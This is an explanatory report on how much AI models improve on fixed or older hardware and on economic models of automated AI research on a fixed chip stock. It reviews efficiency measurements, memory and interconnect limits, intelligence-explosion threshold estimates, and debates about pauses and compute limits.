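Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured models on actual chips, using about a million questions that included real ChatGPT prompts. They divided the share of questions a model answered successfully by the average power the chip drew. On open-ended prompts, an answer counted as a success if a judge, itself a language model, rated it at least as good as the answer of a much larger model. For each year they paired the best small model with the best chip for personal use:

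| Year | Model | Chip | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% |

Answers per watt rose by a factor of 5.3 over the two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. The 3.1 is the ratio of 71.3 to 23.2 and works out to about 1.8 a year. It reflects better models answering more of the questions and doesn't measure whether each answer took less energy. *The Price of Progress* describes the 3.1 as similar to its own 3× a year, although the two results cover different periods and measure different things.

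An owner who kept the 2023 card also could not get the 3.1-fold gain. The Quadro RTX 6000 has 24 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 even at four bits per parameter. Qwen3-8B would fit at 16 bits per parameter, and it answered 57.5 per cent of the questions on average, about 2.5 times as many as Mixtral. Qwen3-14B would fit in compressed form and answered 60 per cent. Most of the gain was therefore available on the old card, assuming the models answer as well there.

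The owner could also store several models and choose between them. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted a question as answered if any of the small models succeeded, the share rose to 88.7 per cent. That is an upper limit, because a real program would have to choose a model before knowing which ones would succeed.

Epoch AI compared models that run on one gaming card with the best models of any size. Based on models released up to August 2025, a single RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500, could run a model as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier, depending on the benchmark. A copy of Epoch AI's chart on Longterm Wiki shows that the comparison switches from the RTX 4090 to the newer RTX 5090, which can run larger models, so some of the progress comes from hardware. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models of any size have been four months behind the best closed ones since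 January 2026, but most of these open-weight models are too large for a gaming card.

Epoch AI's data instead allow a comparison of models of roughly the same size. These four models all have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so each takes up 14 to 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, and the last column shows scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

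| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | 18% | 25% | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 30% | 41% | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 26% | 48% | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 61% | 74% | 42 |

GPQA Diamond has four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25 per cent, and Mistral 7B did no better. GPT-4 scored 31 per cent in June 2023. Less than two years later, a model small enough to fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card scored almost twice that.

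This large gain on fixed hardware applies only to running models. The last model was trained using a much larger teacher model, and its original training would have taken a single H100 more than a century. It also generates reasoning before it answers, so the card produces fewer answers per hour. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to train for particular benchmarks, so the gain in practical use may be smaller.

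Users of old cards report similar gains. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a conference for developers, Ahmad Osman said that the RTX 3090 on which he used to run Llama 2 now runs a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. He considers the Qwen model better than Llama 3 405B, which is 15 times its size, though this is one user's judgement. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so he must be running the model in compressed form. Osman also forecasts that by late 2027 an RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models.

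### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model under export controls that limited its access to the best chips. According to Josephson, the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on H100s, 11 times as many. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) puts the difference in compute at about 10× and describes DeepSeek-V3 as the best open pretrained model at the time.

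Much of the difference comes from better methods. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small part of its 671 billion parameters for each token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion. Latent attention saves memory by storing a compressed record of earlier tokens. Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict several upcoming tokens at once, so it learns more from the same text.

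But the two runs differed in other ways too:

- The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. An hour on an H800 is therefore worth less, and the ratio of chip-hours somewhat understates DeepSeek's advantage.
- DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process faster than 16-bit ones. An older A100 has no circuits for this format.
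- Each company used its own training text, and nobody outside can tell how much of the result is due to better data.
- The hours cover only the final runs. They leave out earlier experiments and failed attempts, which may have taken far more time at one company than at the other.

The ratio of chip-hours, 11, is close to the ratio of compute, 10. If both are accurate, the two companies got about the same number of operations out of each chip-hour, so DeepSeek used fewer chip-hours almost entirely because it needed fewer operations. The slower links may have cancelled out the benefit of 8-bit arithmetic.

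Meta's cluster could therefore have trained about 11 models like DeepSeek-V3 in the time it spent on Llama 3.1 405B. We can't tell from this comparison how good a single model would have been if Meta had used DeepSeek's methods and spent all 30.84 million GPU-hours on it. DeepSeek-V3 also needs more memory than Llama at the same precision, because the machine must store the model's idle experts as well as the active ones.

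### Memory size and memory speed

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the active parameters from its memory. With a single user, this limits the speed to

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ bytes read per token

The table applies this limit to a model with 8 billion parameters on each of four Nvidia chips, listed from oldest to newest. Real speeds are lower than the limit. The specifications come from GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* and, for the B200, from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

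| Chip | Memory | Memory speed | Limit at 16 bits per parameter | Limit at 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 125 tokens/s | 500 tokens/s |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 209 tokens/s | 838 tokens/s |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 300 tokens/s | 1,200 tokens/s |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 500 tokens/s | 2,000 tokens/s |

Nvidia's H200 is in effect a test of how much memory matters. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, it has the same processor as the H100 and no additional FLOP/s, but more and faster memory. Nvidia reports up to 1.9 times the H100's output on Llama 2 70B. The memory is only 1.4 times as fast, so its larger size probably accounts for the rest of the gain.

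A larger memory helps because it lets a chip serve many users at once. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them to calculate the next token in every conversation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data-centre chip gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per unit of energy when it worked on 64 questions at a time as when it worked on one.

However, each conversation needs its own space in memory, because attention uses stored results for every earlier token. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers might store 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each. That comes to 131 kilobytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Once the model is loaded, an A100 has room for four such conversations, an H200 for nine and a B200 for twelve.

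Agents produce very long conversations, so they especially strain older chips. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) identifies memory capacity as a separate limit. When memory is full, a chip can't take on more conversations, even if it is using only a small part of its arithmetic speed and memory speed. SemiAnalysis reports that operators then move some of the results stored for these conversations to ordinary computer memory or to disk, which works only if the software moves them efficiently. A method such as latent attention, which shrinks the stored results, helps most on a chip with little memory.

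### Links and number formats

A model too large for one chip has to run on several, which exchange data for every token. Wing calculates that Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,053 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, including working space. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so the owner must compress the model or divide it between servers. Eight H200s can hold the uncompressed model. DeepSeek-V3 takes far less computation per token than Llama 3.1 405B, but it needs 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it doesn't fit on eight H100s either.

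Inside a server, each A100 exchanges data with the other chips at up to 600 gigabytes per second, and each H100 at up to 900. Connections between servers are slower. Slow links hamper mixture-of-experts models most, because every token has to reach the chips that hold its experts. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system connects 72 chips directly, so an operator can spread the experts across all of them. This technique, called wide expert parallelism, also works across older eight-chip servers. DeepSeek has served its V3 model this way on H800s, using software that keeps the chips calculating while they exchange data.

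Epoch AI built a mathematical model of how fast developers can run large language models on many chips, and found that network delays are a critical limit. It estimates that the speed of an ordinary dense Transformer rises roughly with the cube root of memory speed and falls with the square root of the number of parameters. Quadrupling memory speed, about the difference between an A100 and a B200, makes text generation only 1.6 times as fast. A language model with a quarter of the parameters generates text twice as fast on the same chips. So if better training makes the smaller model as capable as the larger one, switching to it increases speed more than quadrupling memory speed does.

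Old chips can also benefit from low-precision number formats if they only have to store numbers in them. Of the four chips in the table, only the B200 has circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, but an older chip can keep the parameters in memory at 4 bits and convert them to 16 bits just before each calculation. When few people are using the model, reading the memory takes most of the time, so the conversion adds little time compared with what the smaller parameters save. In the table, an A100 reading 4-bit parameters has the same speed limit as a B200 reading 16-bit ones.

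Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has 47 billion parameters, which take up 94 gigabytes at 16 bits and less than 24 at 4 bits. Compression allowed Saad-Falcon and colleagues to fit it on the Quadro RTX 6000, which Nvidia was already selling in 2019. They also found that a larger model at 4 bits does better than a smaller one at higher precision, so the largest model that fits after compression is usually the best choice for an old card.

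Training gains less from this technique because it processes many tokens at once and depends more on arithmetic speed. An 8-bit training method like DeepSeek's therefore saves little time on an A100.

### The largest models of 2026 on older chips

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of how well chips run agents, which takes into account memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens stored and adds about 1,000 new ones. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one GB300 equals eight H200s on this index, although its advantage in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller. The index is a calculation that doesn't account for how mature the software is. In a test with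 the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output.

If providers moved to chips that run models much more cheaply than expected from their FLOP/s, then some of the remaining 3× a year in *The Price of Progress* came from hardware. The error in that estimate is probably smaller than the index implies, because questions like those in GPQA Diamond are much shorter than 262,000 tokens.

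NVIDIA reports an even larger difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open model of 2026. On an Artificial Analysis benchmark that replays recorded programming sessions, a GB300 NVL72 system can serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200. NVIDIA sells both chips, and the figure is its best case. The benchmark also counts an agent only if the system responds fast enough, so it leaves out work that a slower machine could finish overnight.

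The H200 still ran the model, so Nvidia's result is evidence that an older chip can deliver a new model's full capability while serving far fewer users. Software continues to narrow the gap, and *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes steady speed improvements between one generation of chips and the next. People who run their own copy of a model on an old machine mainly need it to fit in memory. For a company with many customers, lower capacity can make an old chip uneconomic long before it becomes unable to run the latest models.

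The limits of old hardware matter less for the world's chips as a whole, because most of the capacity is new. Epoch AI found that each new flagship Nvidia chip makes up most of the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips within three years of its release. By the middle of 2026, according to the Russian report, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300, provided about 73 per cent of the world's capacity for running agents and half of its peak computing power. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold over the previous year, while peak 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If chip production had stopped in mid-2026, new software would have run mainly on machines less than two years old.

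## Theoretical models of AI research on a fixed stock of chips

People wrote almost all the software in the comparisons so far. If AI systems could do this work, existing chips could run the AI researchers as well as the models they work on, and each improvement would let the same chips do more research. Economists and AI forecasters have modelled how far this could go without new hardware. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems do a growing share of the company's development work, but they can't yet design and develop their own successor without people.

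### How many copies the same chips could run

To process one token, a model needs about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. After training a model, a cluster can therefore use it to process tokens about three times as fast as during training, provided its chips stay equally busy.

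Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that a cluster trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. If it spent the next 100 days running the model, it could process 45 trillion tokens, or 5.2 million per second. At 50 tokens per second for each copy, that is enough for about 104,000 copies. The model's size doesn't affect the result because it changes the computation needed for training and running in the same proportion. If a new method cuts the operations per token to a third without making the model worse, the same cluster can run about 312,000 copies.

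Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that the computing power behind a leading model of that time could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second. At that speed, roughly 13 tokens per second, the cluster in the example could run 390,000 copies, which agrees with their estimate. The cluster's total output is the same as before, divided among more copies.

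Real clusters generate text less efficiently than they train models, because slow or full memory leaves much of their arithmetic speed unused. If the chips reach only a quarter of the utilisation they had in training, they can run 26,000 copies instead of 104,000.

A copy may also do much less than a human researcher. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first systems able to do all AI research will need to think for thousands of seconds to achieve what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, and the 104,000 copies in the example would do the work of about a hundred at most. Better software would also reduce this thinking time.

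### The feedback loop and its threshold

More efficient software lets the chips run more AI researchers. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further doubling of efficiency takes more work. If the growth in researchers outweighs the growing difficulty, AI progress speeds up by itself, even with the stock of hardware held fixed. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion.

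They illustrate it with a computer that runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the computer can run two researchers, and after the next doubling four. What happens then depends on how many papers each further doubling takes:

| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | Returns to research, r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
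| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 | Progress slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 | Progress speeds up |

In the last row, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the times add up to eight months. Taken literally, the model predicts infinite efficiency at that point, but physical limits would slow progress earlier.

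The returns to software research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If W is all the research done so far and E is efficiency, then

E = constant · Wʳ

On fixed hardware, the number of AI researchers is proportional to E, and so is the research they do each month. The growth rate of E is r times this new research divided by W. Since W is proportional to E^(1/r), it follows that

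growth rate of E = constant · E^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as efficiency rises, while growth slows down if r is below 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

For a more realistic case, Eth and Davidson assume that AI has taken over all AI research and that the first doubling takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as productive in a little under a year. An old machine could therefore gain a great deal from automated research even without an explosion. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so the three after the first take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. The one-month figure for the first doubling is a guess. Eth and Davidson put the current doubling time at about six months and suppose that a far larger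 research workforce would cut it to a month or two.

### Estimates of the returns

Nobody can observe fully automated AI research yet, so forecasters estimate r from human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year on problems with large datasets, and growth of about 7 per cent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 4, which they advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

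Epoch AI made more careful estimates for several fields. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a later estimate for language models by Ho and Whitfill.

| Field | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given |
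| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | not given |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but Eth and Davidson adjust them before applying them to AI research on fixed hardware. Improvements after the main training run multiply the gains from better training and might double r, and new abilities, which efficiency figures largely miss, might double it again. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical progress took place while researchers' computing power for experiments was growing. They consider an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed, but their final range includes values above and below the threshold of 1, and they based the adjustments on judgment rather than measurement.

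Eth and Davidson consider the image-recognition estimate more relevant to leading AI systems than the estimates for chess and solvers, but it concerns the efficiency of training, whereas the number of copies depends on the efficiency of running a model. And r can't stay above 1 forever, because it would be zero at the physical limit of what a machine can do, where no amount of research would help. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect this limit just above human level, partly because training the first human-level systems will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood.

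### Efficiency and the share of tasks AI can do

If a model uses a single measure of research output, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and distinguishes progress in efficiency, which is how much work a chip does on the tasks AI can already perform, from progress in capability, which is the share of tasks AI can perform.

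The tasks depend on one another. If AI can write code but only people can choose what to investigate, millions of extra programmers soon have nothing useful to do. In Tadepalli's model, the most that unlimited copies can achieve is

maximum research output = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the output of the human researchers on their own, and α is the share of tasks AI can do. σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for a lack of work on others, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. Unlimited copies of the AI can raise research output about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90 per cent.

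Progress in capability raises this ceiling but adds no labour. When AI can do more tasks on a fixed stock of chips, fewer copies work on each task, so research needs efficiency gains to approach the ceiling. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

Tadepalli calculates the two returns from trends of recent years:

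efficiency returns = efficiency growth / growth in research staff

capability returns = k · s · h / ((1 − σ) · growth in research staff)

Growth rates here are natural logarithms, so 0.92 means that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold in a year.

| Input | Main value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth per year | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| Growth in research staff per year | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
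| h, growth per year in the length of tasks AI can complete | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| s, share of h due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| k, how quickly long tasks become rare | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| σ, substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

No complete list of AI research tasks exists, so Tadepalli estimates progress in capability from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. With k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. He multiplies by s because part of the growth in the horizon came from larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out.

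Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the capability returns at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). He then drew the six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. Only the efficiency returns were too low in 37 per cent, only the capability returns in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

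His more robust result is that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because it had the lower returns in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85 per cent of the fastest fifth did.

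That rate is an average of very different estimates. Half the weight goes to the estimate of about 3.2× a year from the falling cost of running open-weight models, which depends heavily on the choice of models. The other half is split equally among estimates for language-model training, image recognition, and the small part of the training gains that doesn't depend on scale. The efficiency returns would be 1.36 using only the estimate from running costs and 0.1 using only the gains that don't depend on scale. Counting experiment compute as a research input raises the denominator, the growth of research inputs, from 0.86 to 1.15 a year and lowers the efficiency returns to 0.8.

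An explosion that barely passes the threshold would begin slowly. At r = 1.07, the simple formula makes each doubling of efficiency take about 4 per cent less time than the last. Efficiency would have to double about 15 times, a gain of about 40,000×, before progress was twice as fast as at the start. For the first several doublings, progress on the same machine would be nearly as fast at r = 0.99 as at r = 1.07.

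The task model also cannot represent full automation of research, because in it people always keep some tasks. AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient at that task. Forecasters who expect full automation soon, or who expect most of the acceleration to come from superhuman judgment, would need a different model.

### How much AI already speeds up research

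In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how strong the feedback between AI capability and AI research is now, rather than where past trends would lead. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the effect of more capable AI on research effort, and the effect of more efficient algorithms on AI capability. If the product is greater than 1, the acceleration in AI progress sustains itself.

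The paper sets the returns to research at exactly 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both appear to grow about threefold a year. It uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to estimate that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to an AI model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain in score must raise research effort by at least 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point.

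The recent figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the company's coding agent. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Research productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points to meet the threshold.

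Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from the engineers' own estimates, and research output rises by less than engineering speed because experiments also need computers. However, 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and they expect the effect per point to be rising. They conclude that AI progress isn't accelerating by itself yet but may do so before long. In a note published by METR (2026), two members of the team call the numbers "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

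This result is compatible with Tadepalli's, because the 9 per cent is AI's contribution today, while his efficiency returns concern how fast software would improve once AI supplies most of the research labour.

### Gains that need larger training runs

The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues treats an efficiency gain as equivalent to more training compute, so better algorithms can replace chips without limit. The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many past gains depended on ever larger training runs. To show why this matters, Cunningham and colleagues compare two formulas, in which C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute:

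C = A · T

C = min(A, T) · T

The expression min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. Suppose T stays at 100 while A rises from 10 to 100 and then to 1,000. Under the first formula, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and then to 100,000. Under the second, it also rises from 1,000 to 10,000 but then stops, because the machine is too small to benefit from the last improvement. They describe the second formula as an extreme case.

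In reply, Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers may have found methods for large training runs because their computers kept growing. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that are useful only when computing power stays constant. If the number of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems could look for ways to make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. They also mention the opposite concern, that each increase in computing scale made new easy discoveries possible, so research at a fixed scale would run out of them sooner.

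The NanoGPT speedrun somewhat supports the idea of redirecting research, because contestants have kept finding faster ways to train a model on the same eight chips. But most of their gains came from existing papers and software, some of which were produced by people with much larger computers. It is unclear how fast the contest would have progressed without that earlier work.

A lab with a fixed stock of chips can also increase the size of its largest training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its 2024 research compute for final training runs. The company could have made a final run several times larger on the same chips by giving up experiments, but it could do this only once.

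### Compute and time for experiments

The remaining 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. On a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers and their experiments have to share the same hardware. If AI systems produce ideas a hundred times as fast but can't test any more of them than before, progress may hardly speed up.

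In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute, which is zero if research needs the two in fixed proportions and above 1 if either can largely replace the other. Tadepalli reports that they got 2.58 when they counted all research compute, and −0.10, which is effectively zero, when they measured compute by the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models. These estimates suggest that labour can largely replace compute only if research doesn't depend on experiments at that scale.

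This disagreement matters when the stock of chips is fixed. If an experiment means training a model of a given quality, better algorithms reduce the compute it needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. But if researchers have to test each idea at the size of the latest large model, and developers use every efficiency gain to make that model more capable instead of training it with less compute, the number of experiments stays the same.

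Eth and Davidson expect researchers to find ways around the shortage of compute. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. A large supply of automated researchers could check experiments for mistakes before running them, stop them as soon as the result is clear, and analyse each result in more depth. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little training, such as better prompts and better programs around a finished model. Eth and Davidson concede that having to use such workarounds would slow progress, which is one reason they lowered their estimate of r. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, which he names as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

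The largest training runs also take months, which limits how quickly one generation of AI can produce the next. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten them. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can cut the run to a third of its length and still train the model with ten times as much effective compute. Eth and Davidson therefore think training time is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent it.

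### Training data

If most software progress comes from better data, as Beren Millidge argues, more AI researchers will help only if they can produce or find such data. Cunningham and colleagues list data among the possible bottlenecks. They think filtering web text brings only a one-time gain, because the web contains a limited amount of good text.

They are more optimistic about data for training after the initial run. People are only beginning to learn how to build good practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI systems could help design them. The 2024 study of released language models also gives some reason to doubt that data will run short, since it attributed most algorithmic progress to methods that learn more from the same amount of text. On fixed hardware, though, models that write and check new training material use chips that could otherwise train models or run experiments.

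Practice tasks are easiest to produce where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and the tuning of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider it plausible that AI will first accelerate in a narrow range of abilities that includes much of AI research. AI's efficiency on the same chips could then rise faster and faster, while its performance on work that is hard to check improved much more slowly. Gains on older hardware would therefore be very uneven. But narrow progress might spread, for instance if an AI system that optimises benchmarks discovers a method for learning from far fewer examples.

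### Limits to parallel work

Economic models usually allow for some duplication when more people work on the same problem. Tadepalli's model, for example, raises research output to a power λ of at most 1. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as much research output brings ten times the progress. Progress can still become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers.

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell argues that the amount of research people or machines can usefully do at once depends on tools for dividing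 the work, coordinating it and combining the results.

Whether an explosion happens then depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research labour grows, the usual threshold for r still applies. If they improve more slowly, but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they only keep pace with ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. An explosion is still impossible in Trammell's model when r is below 1, but it is no longer guaranteed when r is above 1.

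AI research has two such limits. The first is that many steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at a time but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Faster chips would, but a fixed stock of hardware excludes them, so the only way to speed up an experiment is to use methods that need fewer steps in sequence. The second limit is coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they choose different plans and learn from one another's results.

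Trammell expects AI systems to coordinate much better than people in some ways, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. This could cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, though developers might be able to make them more varied. Better judgment in each copy would speed up research without a larger team. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he thinks forecasts of its timing will be unreliable until someone measures these limits.

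He suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun and measuring how much they improve it in a fixed time. A related METR test, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, measured how much agents improved the speedrun for a given amount of money. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human contributors kept producing improvements for longer. The curve for the agents comes from a single run, and it doesn't show whether they ran out of easy improvements or had difficulty working in parallel.

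## Historical and policy arguments about pauses and compute limits

Governments or companies could also hold AI back on purpose, by pausing development or by limiting the computing power developers may use. Overhang comes up in debates about both. Critics of a pause worry that better chips would accumulate in the meantime, causing a sudden jump in AI capability when development resumed. Critics of compute limits worry that better algorithms would let developers do more and more with the chips they are allowed to use.

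Only the worry about compute limits concerns hardware overhang as defined here, because the hardware stays the same while the software improves. The argument about pauses uses Stein-Perlman's definition, in which an overhang exists if developers could quickly scale up their training runs.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger describes a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that then ends completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train models with much more compute than before, and AI returns to its old trend in a short burst. Safety researchers would have less time to study each new level of capability, and society less time to get used to it. Steady progress might therefore be safer than a pause followed by a jump.

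This argument holds only if chipmakers keep investing even though some of their largest customers need fewer chips, the ban ends suddenly, and investors and researchers return. Developers must also know how to turn a large increase in compute into a better model without having trained models of intermediate size.

Estimates of how much more computing power the same money would buy after a pause vary widely. A reader commenting on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much after three years. The reader assumed that Nvidia would release three new generations of gaming cards in that time, each four times as good at running models as the last. If performance per dollar instead grew by 49 per cent a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same money would buy 3.3 times as much.

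The size of the jump also depends on what the pause covers. If all AI research stops, only the chips improve, but if only the largest training runs stop, researchers keep improving the software too. If software efficiency triples each year, it would improve by a factor of 27 over three years. Combined with better chips, this would make a dollar spent on training go about 90 times as far as before the pause. Most of that gain would also be available on the old chips.

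### Catching up or starting where work stopped

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of what happens after a pause ends. In one, AI capabilities follow an underlying curve, and a company that has paused soon catches up with it. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

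To choose between the models, he asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. Research on scaling laws suggests that early developers would have wasted much of that compute, since even Kaplan's 2020 rule divided it badly between model size and training text. Developers need to know how to use a large computer as well as have one, and some of that knowledge comes from earlier large training runs.

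Stein-Perlman also lists ways that AI progress feeds further progress. Better models bring in revenue, attract investment and staff, produce data on how people use them, and help with research. A pause interrupts all of these, making a full return to the old trend less likely.

If a limit on training is permanent and nobody can evade it, the accumulated chips don't matter, because no one can use them for larger runs. A jump in capability becomes possible if the limit expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a rival country makes a breakthrough. Stein-Perlman therefore advises lawmakers to plan how a limit will end, for example by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety audits of training runs.

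Even after a large jump, AI might be less advanced than it would have been without the pause. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* separates the claim that an overhang would make a pause harmful from the weaker claim that it would make a pause less helpful than it first appears. A pause would be harmful only if fast progress later did more damage than the delay prevented. Stein-Perlman considers this possible because time is most valuable when AI is close to being very dangerous, and a jump would shorten that period.

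### The search for precedents

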